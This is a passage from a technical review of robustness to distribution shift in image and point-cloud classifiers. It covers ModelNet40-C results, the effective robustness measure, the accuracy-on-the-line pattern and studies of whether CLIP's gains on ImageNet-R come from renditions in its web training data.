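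Nearly all the gains from the second kind of training were on LiDAR, where accuracy rose by 13.4 points on average, and occlusion, where it rose by 10.5. Both resemble the partly hidden copies used in training, and the networks had done badly on them before. Accuracy on background points, which matched nothing in the training, fell by 1.4 points even though there was plenty of room for improvement. Rotation and Gaussian noise did match the training, but the networks already handled them well, and accuracy barely changed. The exception was impulse noise, where accuracy rose by 5.8 points although nothing in the training directly matched it.

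The team trained the networks three times from different random starting points. PointMLP had the lowest corrupted error in one run and PointNet++ in the other two, while RIConv++ was in the top two each time. A difference of a point or two between single runs is therefore too small to rank the leading networks, and most papers report only single runs.

Chowdhury and colleagues warn that their numbers are not comparable with the published ModelNet40-C leaderboard. The use of ten classes is enough to rule out a comparison, and the mCE cannot be compared either because the leaderboard has no reference model. The table also shows the scoring effect described above. PointNet++ trained with the penalty has nearly the same corrupted error as the ordinary DGCNN (19.9% against 19.4%), but its mCE is 22.5% higher.

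### The best current results

The lowest error on the full benchmark comes from large pre-trained models. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (Li, Ma and Yin, 2026) starts from Uni3D-B, a model pre-trained to match 3D shapes with images and text. Ordinary fine-tuning on ModelNet40 gave an error of 18.9%. The paper's method, PSFT, keeps the pre-trained network fixed and trains a few small added parts. It also discards the points that contribute most to the network's summary of the shape, because earlier research found that these are often outliers. PSFT lowered the error to 14.2%, and adding WOLFMix, which trains on deformed and mixed shapes, lowered it to 12.6%.

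The results below come from different protocols, so the errors are comparable only between rows with the same test.

| Model | Training on ModelNet40 | Test | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni3D-B with PSFT and WOLFMix | clean, deformed and mixed shapes | 40 classes, all severities | 12.6% |
| Uni3D-B with PSFT | clean shapes | 40 classes, all severities | 14.2% |
| PCT, best entry on the repository's leaderboard | mixed shapes (PointCutMix) | 40 classes, all severities | 16.3% |
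| Mapper-GNN | clean shapes | 40 classes, all severities | 20.4% |
| RIConv++ with penalty | rotated, noisy and partly hidden shapes | 10 classes, all severities | 17.7% |
| Uni3D-Large, zero-shot | none | 40 classes, severity 5 only | 40.9% |
| Uni3D-Large, adapting during the test | none | 40 classes, severity 5 only | 30.3% |

The last two rows are from Tamjidi and colleagues. Their model received only the class names, in captions beginning "a point cloud of a", and its error on clean ModelNet40 shapes was already 21.2%. In the last row, it also adjusted its answers as it processed the unlabelled test shapes, a form of test-time adaptation.

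Two details in the PSFT paper are easy to misread. It uses "mER" for the average over the 15 corruptions, but Sun and colleagues use that abbreviation for a different average, which weights every class equally regardless of its number of objects. Its errors for six older networks also match those of Sun and colleagues exactly, so the comparison with those networks mixes results from two codebases and two training recipes. The comparison between Uni3D-B with and without PSFT doesn't have this problem.

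Models can rank differently on different benchmarks. With PSFT but without WOLFMix, Uni3D-B had a lower error on ModelNet40-C (14.2%) than ULIP-2, another pre-trained model (14.9%). On ModelNet-C, ULIP-2 had the better mCE (0.530 against 0.566).

The best model on ModelNet40-C now struggles mainly with shapes that have missing sides. Uni3D-B with PSFT and WOLFMix had an error of 7.0% on clean shapes and between 7.0% and 11.1% on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Background points, on which PointNet failed almost completely, raised its error by only one percentage point. Its error was 40.1% on occlusion and 42.6% on LiDAR, and these two corruptions account for 44% of all its errors on corrupted shapes. WOLFMix lowered the occlusion error by only 1.1 percentage points and slightly raised the LiDAR error.

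## Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

Taori and colleagues compare two classifiers to ask what it means for one model to be more robust than another. The first labels 80% of ordinary test images and 75% of shifted ones correctly. The second scores 90% and 76%. The second is the better choice for anyone who expects only shifted images, since it makes slightly fewer mistakes on them. But its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, while the first model's drops only 5, so Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust.

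The size of the drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show how robust a model is, because a worse model can have a smaller generalisation gap, as the adversarially trained ResNet-50 does on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model's accuracy on shifted data with that of other models with the same ordinary accuracy.

### Effective robustness and relative robustness

The comparison begins with standard models, which nobody designed for robustness and which learned only from ImageNet's usual training set. Each one becomes a point on a chart, with ordinary accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. A line through the points gives β(*x*), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model whose ordinary accuracy is *x*. Effective robustness, written ρ, is a model's height above that line:

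$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. Standard models scatter around zero.

Calculating the effective robustness of the opening pair of classifiers requires knowing how accurate models with the same ordinary accuracy usually are on the shifted images. Suppose models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually reach 68% on the shifted images, and models with 90% usually reach 81%. The first classifier, at 75%, is then 7 points better than expected, and the second, at 76%, is 5 points worse. If the usual figures were 74% and 75%, both classifiers would be 1 point better than expected, so their effective robustness would be equal.

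Relative robustness, written τ, is for judging an intervention, such as a new way of training. It compares the changed model *f′* with the model *f* that the researchers started from:

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f)$$

An intervention can have positive effective robustness even if it lowers both accuracies, as long as accuracy on the shifted data falls by less than the line predicts. This happened on two video test sets, where a model's score depends on the worst of the frames near a chosen one. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. But among the ResNet-50s, relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points respectively, so the networks without adversarial training were more accurate on the difficult frames on average.

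Relative robustness alone has the opposite weakness. A larger network or longer training usually raises accuracy on both standard and shifted data, and the gain on shifted data may be no more than expected from the line. Taori and colleagues therefore say a useful intervention should score above zero on both measures. Few of the models they tested did, and none scored high on both.

### Why the axes are stretched

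The line is straight only after a change of scale. The logit of an accuracy *x* is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and the baseline is a straight line in logits:

$$\text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}\qquad\qquad \text{logit}\big(\beta(x)\big)=w\cdot\text{logit}(x)+b$$

An ordinary least-squares fit gives *w* and *b*. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% accuracy is a step of 0.41, and going from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.75 because it halves the number of mistakes.

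A straight line fitted to plain percentages eventually goes below 0% and above 100%, which accuracy can't do. The logit scale has no such limits, and Taori and colleagues found that it gave the best linear fits. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used the closely related probit scale, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, and also found much more precise trends than on unscaled axes.

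### A worked example with ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues published enough error rates to fit a small baseline. The table converts them to accuracy for six standard networks, with ImageNet-200 again as the control. The last column comes from a line fitted to these six points.

| Network | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-R | Prediction for ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
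| ResNeXt-50 | 92.9% | 37.7% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 92.9% | 39.3% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 40.5% |
| ResNeXt-101, smaller version | 93.2% | 42.0% | 40.5% |
| ResNeXt-101, larger version | 93.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% |

The fit gives *w* = 1.146 and *b* = −3.384, and no network is more than 1.5 points away from its prediction.

AugMix combines simple image operations at random, and DeepAugment passes training images through an image-processing network with random distortions inside it. A ResNet-50 trained with both gets 92.0% on ImageNet-200, which is a logit of 2.442. Multiplying by 1.146 and subtracting 3.384 gives −0.585, which converts back to a predicted ImageNet-R accuracy of 35.8%. Its actual accuracy on ImageNet-R is 46.8%, so its effective robustness is 11.0 points.

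| Version of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-R | Predicted | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 35.8% | +11.0 | +10.7 |
| Trained on restyled images | 91.1% | 41.5% | 32.8% | +8.7 | +5.4 |
| AugMix only | 92.9% | 41.1% | 39.2% | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 93.0% | 37.2% | 39.7% | −2.5 | +1.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 74.9% | 31.4% | 10.6% | +20.8 | −4.7 |

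Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images, helped a little on renditions, but a standard network with the same accuracy on photographs would probably have gained more. AugMix alone added 5.0 points on renditions, but about three of those would be expected from its better accuracy on photographs.

The adversarially trained network has the highest effective robustness in the table, 20.8 points, and the lowest accuracy on renditions. The 20.8 points are very uncertain because the six standard networks all lie between 92.1% and 93.8% on ImageNet-200, while this one is at 74.9%, 17 points below the lowest of them. A rough 95% interval for the line at 74.9% runs from 4% to 26%, so the effective robustness could be from about 5 to 28 points, and even that range assumes that the trend stays straight so far from the data. For the network with DeepAugment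 and AugMix, the same method gives 8 to 14 points. Unscaled accuracies don't work here, because a straight line through them predicts that the adversarially trained network gets −36% of renditions right.

Taori and colleagues did the same analysis using the standard models in their much larger collection. For DeepAugment with AugMix, they report effective robustness of 10.2 points on a ResNet-50 and 11.2 on a ResNeXt-101. The six-network line gives 11.0 and 8.3, so the choice of baseline changed the ResNeXt-101 result by about three points and reversed the order of the two networks. Effective robustness values from different baselines are therefore only roughly comparable.

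The highest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNet-R was 29.1 points, for a model trained on extra data. Extra data didn't always help, and several ResNets trained on 100 million Flickr images or all of ImageNet-21K were near or below zero. The best model without extra data was an adversarially trained network with added layers that remove noise from its internal features. It had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Adversarial training can therefore improve some networks' accuracy on renditions, though it didn't for the ResNet-50 above.

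Hendrycks and colleagues saw DeepAugment as proof that ordinary accuracy strongly predicts shifted accuracy but is "not decisive", and that robustness interventions can work on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues had concluded that most interventions add little on natural shifts, and they pointed out that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of −0.08 points. Both findings can be true because effective robustness describes performance on one particular shift, so any description of this ResNet-50 as "robust" or "not robust" should name the test.

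It also did very well on ImageNet-C, with an effective robustness of 14.2 points, compared with 13.3 for a ResNet-50 trained on four of the ImageNet-C corruptions.

### How widely the line holds

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, and the pattern is now called accuracy on the line, after their paper. They measured each linear fit with R², the share of variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. The table gives some of their results. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

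| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, new photographs collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | simulated brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
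| Wildlife photographs, models pre-trained on ImageNet | photographs from other cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | photographs from other cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10.2, modern networks followed the same trend as older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image based on the most similar training images. Training for longer or on more images of the same kind only moved a model along the same line, even with training sets ranging from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10.

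Nothing in the usual theory predicts such regularity. The older theorems give an upper limit on how far the two accuracies can differ, and any pattern within that limit would satisfy them. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model in which the line does appear. Imagine two classes, each a round cloud of points in a space with *d* dimensions. The clouds have their centres at +μ and −μ and the same spread σ. A linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary at right angles to some direction θ, which has length 1. Its accuracy depends only on how many spreads lie between the boundary and the centre of a cloud. With Φ⁻¹ for the probit,

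$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)=\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma}$$

The shift then multiplies the centre by α, moves it a distance β (a plain number here) in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. Putting the new centre and spread into the same formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,(\theta\cdot\Delta)$$

In a very high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. The last term is therefore tiny, and every linear classifier lies close to a single line with slope α/γ.

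The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. It fails if an attacker chooses Δ after looking at the models. It can also fail if some models had extra training data that contained information about Δ, and those models may then lie above the line. And it fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds and not just their size.

Miller and colleagues checked the last of these conditions on real images. Gaussian noise treats every pixel independently, while neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so the noise changes the shape of the data. On CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44 with this noise but 0.93 with noise that had the same statistical structure as the photographs. This is good support for the model, though they acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why accuracy follows a line closely under fog but not under ordinary noise. They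 also found that each corruption followed a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and left the reason open.

### Where the line breaks

The most extreme exception in their study is Camelyon17, in which models look for tumours in images of breast cancer tissue and the shifted test comes from a hospital that is absent from the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on hospitals seen in training, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. A model's height above a line fitted to such points would therefore be a very poor measure of its robustness.

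The linear trend breaks down in a more orderly way on ImageNet-A. The dataset contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ordinary accuracy than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that point, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Because the trend bends sharply there, they had to fit a separate line on each side. A single line would make models near the bend look unusually fragile only because of how the test set was built.

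In both cases, higher ordinary accuracy at least doesn't do systematic harm. It could do harm when a model relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows that mostly appear on grass and camels that mostly appear on sand, so that a model may take any animal on grass for a cow. A model that relies more on the grass would do better on the ordinary test and worse on cows at the beach, so the points on the chart should slope downwards.

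In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks…* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues asked why this so rarely appears in benchmarks. They derived the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious patterns, and showed that the upward line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still have the line, so they concluded that these benchmarks are poorly specified for testing such reliance. They recommend datasets from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which change the usual patterns abruptly.

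*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes a narrow criticism. ImageNet-R can still measure how well a classifier handles drawings even if accuracy on it rises linearly with ordinary accuracy. But a good score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the classifier has learned to ignore misleading background cues such as grass.

A line that slopes upward across all the images can also hide a downward trend on some of them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each model classified correctly. They then used an optimisation program to search for the subset of images on which higher ordinary accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. They measured the trend with a correlation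 coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1.

In a set of wildlife photographs, the correlation was 0.89 over all the shifted images and −0.77 over a subset of up to 1,000 (about 16%). Many photographs in the subset showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras. In a set of chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images (77%). The effect was much weaker when the shifted data were sketches, with only about 250 of 3,929 images showing a clear downward trend.

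A search for reversals will tend to find some, so any it finds need checking. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept a strong upward trend, and subsets of the most misclassified images had almost no trend, so difficulty or bad labels alone don't explain the reversal. Both groups of models were tested on the same images, though, so a stronger test would be to collect new infrared photographs and see whether the trend reverses on them too.

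### One baseline for models with different training data

The ImageNet validation set is ordinary data for a network trained on ImageNet, but it is already somewhat shifted for CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this difference can make comparisons of the models' robustness badly misleading.

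One study compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP-style models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models lay mostly above the ImageNet models' line and seemed more robust. With accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC there instead, the ImageNet models seemed more robust, although the models and the shifted test were the same. A model looks robust when the ordinary test differs from its training data, because its score there is low and the line therefore predicts a low score on the shifted test.

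Their correction uses one ordinary test set for each kind of training data. With *x* and *y* for a model's accuracy on the two, the baseline becomes a plane instead of a line:

$$\text{logit}\big(\beta(x,y)\big)=w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b$$

To fit it, they trained models on each dataset and on mixtures of the two. Captioned images have no class labels, so a program assigned them by matching the captions with ImageNet's class names.

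The difference was largest for LAION, another collection of captioned web images. Across 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, ImageNet accuracy alone predicted ImageNet-R accuracy with an R² of 0.216. Adding accuracy on a LAION test set raised the R² to 0.982. The table gives average effective robustness on ImageNet-R, in points. Both baselines were fitted to models with all three kinds of training, which is why the ImageNet models don't average zero in the first column.

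| Models | ImageNet accuracy only | ImageNet and LAION accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | −9.5 | −0.5 |
| Trained on LAION | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| Downloaded OpenCLIP models, trained on LAION | +39.8 | +7.5 |
| LAION models fine-tuned with WiSE-FT | +13.1 | +7.4 |

OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and WiSE-FT averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Over four shifted test sets, the LAION models' average fell from 6.0 points to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that these zero-shot models are generally no more robust than standard classifiers once the comparison accounts for all the ordinary accuracies. The last two rows fit that conclusion less well. The team drew no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT because it is unclear exactly what the training distribution of an averaged model is.

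How much the correction shows depends on what the LAION test set contains. Web images include drawings, so accuracy on that set may already reflect some skill with drawings, and controlling for it would remove part of what ImageNet-R is meant to measure. Shi and colleagues say it is unclear whether such test sets still count as shifted for models with very large training sets. A LAION model can be good at recognising drawings and still show little robustness after the correction, because its accuracy on them is about what its results on both kinds of familiar data would predict.

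The method also requires knowledge of the training data. When a company keeps its data private, outsiders can't build the matching test set, so effective robustness measured against ImageNet alone is often the only figure available for the strongest models. It is safest to treat that figure as describing how the model differs from ImageNet classifiers, not as the effect of a better training method.

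### The same name for a ratio

Some researchers define effective robustness differently. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, defines it as shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, and warns readers that this differs from the older definition. The opening pair have ratios of 0.94 and 0.84.

The two definitions rank models the same way when the models have equal ordinary accuracy, as they nearly do in Ponnock's main comparisons. They can disagree when the accuracies differ, because the ratio isn't measured against the trend for standard models. In the ImageNet-R example, the plain ResNet-50 keeps 39% of its ordinary accuracy and the larger ResNeXt-101 keeps 45%, although both are standard networks close to the same line. The ratio therefore includes the ordinary benefit of a bigger network in its measure of robustness.

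The choice of definition can reverse a finding. Ponnock trained small vision transformers to copy the attention patterns of an already trained network, and stopped each run when its accuracy levelled off. Over 15 runs, the ratio rose with the length of training, with a correlation of 0.978. When he recomputed the results as height above a fitted baseline, the trend was negative. Readers therefore need to check which formula a paper uses before comparing its numbers with those from other papers.

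## Checking whether the training data already contained the shift

A test set is shifted only relative to a particular training set. ImageNet-R is shifted for models trained on ImageNet, because ImageNet's annotators were told to select photographs and mostly did. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) estimates that renditions make up only 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training images. The paper also reports that ResNet-50s trained on about a million ImageNet images that a program had classified as photographs performed almost the same as those trained on unfiltered ImageNet images, so the few renditions in the training set have little effect.

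But the same team estimates that renditions make up 7.9% to 13.9% (about 16 million or more) of the 200 million captioned web images in LAION-200M.

Sample contamination means the training data include copies or near-copies of test items, such as a cartoon from ImageNet-R. Domain contamination means the training data include other images in the same style, such as different cartoons. A search for duplicates can find copies, but it will miss images that only share a style.

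### The Instagram result

In the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 pretrained to predict the hashtags of about a billion Instagram images and then trained on ImageNet. Its error on ImageNet-R was 24.2%, against 57.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. Its error on the ordinary photographs of ImageNet-200 fell much less, from 6.2% to 4.1%. The trend line through six standard networks predicts about 44% error on ImageNet-R for a network that good on photographs. The much lower actual error is a warning sign that the Instagram images may already have included renditions like those in ImageNet-R.

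Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, by contrast, lowered a ResNet-50's error by only 1.1 points. The Instagram set is about 70 times as large, which could explain some of the difference. But people post a lot of art on Instagram, and Hendrycks and colleagues saw no reason to think anyone had filtered it out.

On ImageNet-C, training on Instagram images lowered the ResNeXt-101's mCE from 66.7 to 51.7, while training on altered copies of ImageNet photographs (DeepAugment with AugMix) lowered it further, to 44.5. On ImageNet-R's renditions, the Instagram network did better, with an error of 24.2% against 47.9% for the network trained on altered copies. This fits the idea that the Instagram images included renditions, but renditions can't fully explain the benefit of those images, which also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs, from 10.2% to 45.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded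 that, without examining the training images, they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was a shift for this network.

### CLIP's score, and the search for copies

CLIP made this check more important. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that the best zero-shot CLIP model got 88.9% on ImageNet-R and 76.2% on ImageNet. A ResNet-101 does about as well on ImageNet but gets only 39.3% on ImageNet-R. The best earlier model in the comparison on ImageNet-R, another network pre-trained on Instagram images, got 80.0%, although it beat CLIP by ten points on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues thought CLIP's gain on ImageNet-R probably reflected the large amount of "creative content" in its training data.

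The CLIP team also searched the 400 million training images for copies of test images. CLIP's own similarity measure was unsuitable because it scored different soccer balls as near-identical and missed copies of furry or striped images that had been resized with a different method. So they trained a separate network to match an image with cropped, compressed and recoloured versions of itself. Across 35 test sets, this detector flagged a median of 2.2% of the images and at most 21.5%. The team then compared CLIP's accuracy on each full test set with its accuracy on the unflagged images. The largest estimated benefit from overlap was 0.6 percentage points, and on most sets it was below 0.1.

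This is decent evidence that copies did little to raise CLIP's scores, but nobody could check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) adds that OpenAI has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot check the analysis. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) raises the same problem across the field, where model developers have done most of the audits themselves. Even a perfect copy detector would not show whether the training data contained other cartoons in the same style.

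### Tracing the gain to the training images

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its effective robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the captions used in testing, and the contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls matching image-caption pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart.

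To isolate the effect of the training captions, "Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" recovers the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. It compares a ResNet-50 trained to match the images with this text, as CLIP does, with another trained to predict the class labels of the same images. Both models followed roughly the same trend on the shifted test sets, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting from CLIP's own text encoder raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

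They also ran the reverse experiment, with CLIP-like images and almost no language. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without their text, then taught it class names from the 11% of images whose text mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

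Contrastive training on ImageNet also gave little or no effective robustness. Rewording the test captions sometimes increased it, but accuracy fell, and the gain was no larger than mixing in random guesses would give. The number of training images couldn't explain CLIP's robustness either, since more images of the same kind only move a model along the trend line. Fang and colleagues concluded that the choice of training images explains nearly all of it. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise found that CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet images had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on shifted test sets.

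The models trained on captioned ImageNet images reached only about 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 10.9% on ImageNet-R, so the comparison was made at accuracies far below CLIP's. A larger problem is that crediting "the training images" doesn't identify what about them helped. CLIP might have learned better features from more varied photographs, or it might have seen many drawings.

### Removing the images that resemble the test set

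Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, took on the second possibility by removing suspicious images from LAION-200M and retraining CLIP. They measured similarity, *s*, by comparing the internal representations that a CLIP model gives two images. For each test image *t*, they found its closest match in ImageNet's training set, and then deleted every LAION image *x* that was closer still:

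$$\text{delete } x \text{ if } s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)\ \text{ for any test image } t$$

Suppose the ImageNet training image most similar to a cartoon lighthouse in the test set is a photograph, with a similarity of 0.6. A web image of another cartoon lighthouse with a similarity of 0.8 must be deleted, but a cartoon castle at 0.5 can stay. After the deletions, the web images are no closer to the test set than ImageNet's photographs are. The team also added the ImageNet training images to the remaining web images to make the comparison exact.

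| Images deleted | Number deleted | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 69.5% | 46.9% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 69.4% | 44.8% |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

Accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by 3.4 points when the team removed training images that closely resembled its test images, and by 5.0 points when they did the same for all six test sets. The retrained model still scored 44.8% on sketches, while a model trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy would get about 14%. The team concluded that highly similar images contribute to CLIP's success but can't be the main factor.

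The method handles sample contamination well. It was needed because 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images had near-copies in the full LAION-400M collection, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet. About 2.7% of ImageNet's validation photographs also have near-copies in its own training set.

Domain contamination remained, because images such as the cartoon castle stayed in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that many sketches of other animals and objects were still there. They thought the boundaries of a domain were too vague to remove one fairly, but they did remove one a year later.

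### Removing renditions altogether

The 2024 study uses texture to separate natural images from renditions. Natural images, meaning photographs or something close to them, keep their fine surface texture, while renditions have flat or simplified texture. Images with elements of both, or of neither, are ambiguous. For example, a photograph with a watermark or a fake background is natural, a stylised object against a plain wall is a rendition, and a tattoo on a clearly visible hand is ambiguous.

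One annotator applied the rule to 19,000 random LAION-200M images, at 750 to 1,000 images an hour. The team trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these and kept one for natural images and one for renditions. They set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the images it accepted in a validation set were correct. At these thresholds, the classifiers accepted only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions, so most of the collection fell into neither group. The resulting datasets were LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

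Two more annotators later relabelled the 3,000 test images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label on 93% of them. The natural classifier's precision on these images was 95%, slightly below its target, so LAION-Natural probably still contains some pictures that aren't photographs. If any of those are renditions, a model trained on LAION-Natural would score higher on renditions than it would if trained on photographs alone.

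The team then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. One was LAION-Natural and another was a random sample of LAION-200M. In two others, they replaced 13 or 16 million natural images with renditions. The table gives average accuracy over five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The cleaned versions of the test sets keep only the images that the strict classifiers placed in the right group.

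| Training set | Natural tests | Rendition tests | Natural, cleaned | Rendition, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88% | 21.98% | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| With 13 million renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| With 16 million renditions | 36.92% | 41.46% | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample | 37.62% | 40.66% | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on natural images stayed about the same, but accuracy on renditions fell by almost half, and by more than half on the cleaned tests.

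The random sample differs from LAION-Natural in more than its renditions, since it also has many ambiguous images and may cover other subjects. The two mixed sets largely address this problem, because swapping in renditions was enough to restore accuracy. They also explain why the 2023 deletions lowered accuracy so little. By the strict classifier's count, at least 6.4% of the 187 million remaining images were renditions. That is roughly 12 million, close to the number that restored CLIP's accuracy here.

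CLIP learned something about renditions from photographs, since its accuracy of 17.81% is far above the less than 1% that guessing would give with 200 or more classes. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the LAION-Natural model's effective robustness on renditions was much closer to that of ImageNet-trained networks than to that of CLIP models trained on unfiltered web images.

### Photographs inside ImageNet-R

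The same labelling turned up a smaller problem in the test sets. In a sample of 1,000 ImageNet-R images, the annotator labelled 859 as renditions, 119 as ambiguous and 22 as natural. The classifiers labelled a larger share of the whole set as natural, 3.6% at the strict threshold and 9.8% at the ordinary one. The team treats the strict figure as a lower bound, but it exceeds the 2.2% from the hand labels, so the classifiers probably mistook some renditions or ambiguous images for natural ones. The hand labels suggest that ImageNet-R contains between 400 and 900 natural images.

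Photographs in ImageNet-R have a modest effect on scores. If 2.2% of the set consists of photographs as easy to classify as ordinary ones, ResNet-50's accuracy drops from 36.1% on the whole set to 34.8% on the remaining images. If the share is 9.8%, accuracy on the remaining images drops to about 30%.

Cleaning also discards many clear renditions. The cleaned ImageNet-R has 15,847 images, so the strict classifier threw out almost half of the set to remove the roughly 14% that aren't clear renditions. The classifier is itself a CLIP model, and it keeps the images it most clearly classifies as renditions. Some of the other test sets needed cleaning more. In DomainNet-Painting, one of the seven rendition sets, 101 of the 1,000 sampled images were natural.

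### Mixing photographs and renditions

For developers who want a model to handle both kinds of image, the 2024 study also varied the ratio of renditions to natural images while keeping the total fixed. The main text gives the best ratio as between 1:3 and 1:1, but the chart's caption gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1. Only 1:1 falls in both ranges. The 57-million-image sets in the table can't resolve the conflict, because the supply of renditions ran out at about 1:2.6.

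Adding renditions to a training set with a fixed number of photographs quickly raised accuracy on renditions and slightly raised accuracy on photographs. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs helps a model classify renditions, but an added rendition helps much more than an added photograph.

### How far the conclusion reaches

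All of these CLIP models used the same small architecture, ViT-B/32, and were trained on at most 57 million images. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP was trained on 400 million images and scores 69.2% on ImageNet-R, and the strongest current models are larger still. These results therefore don't show whether training on a large enough set of photographs could enable a model to recognize objects in cartoons.

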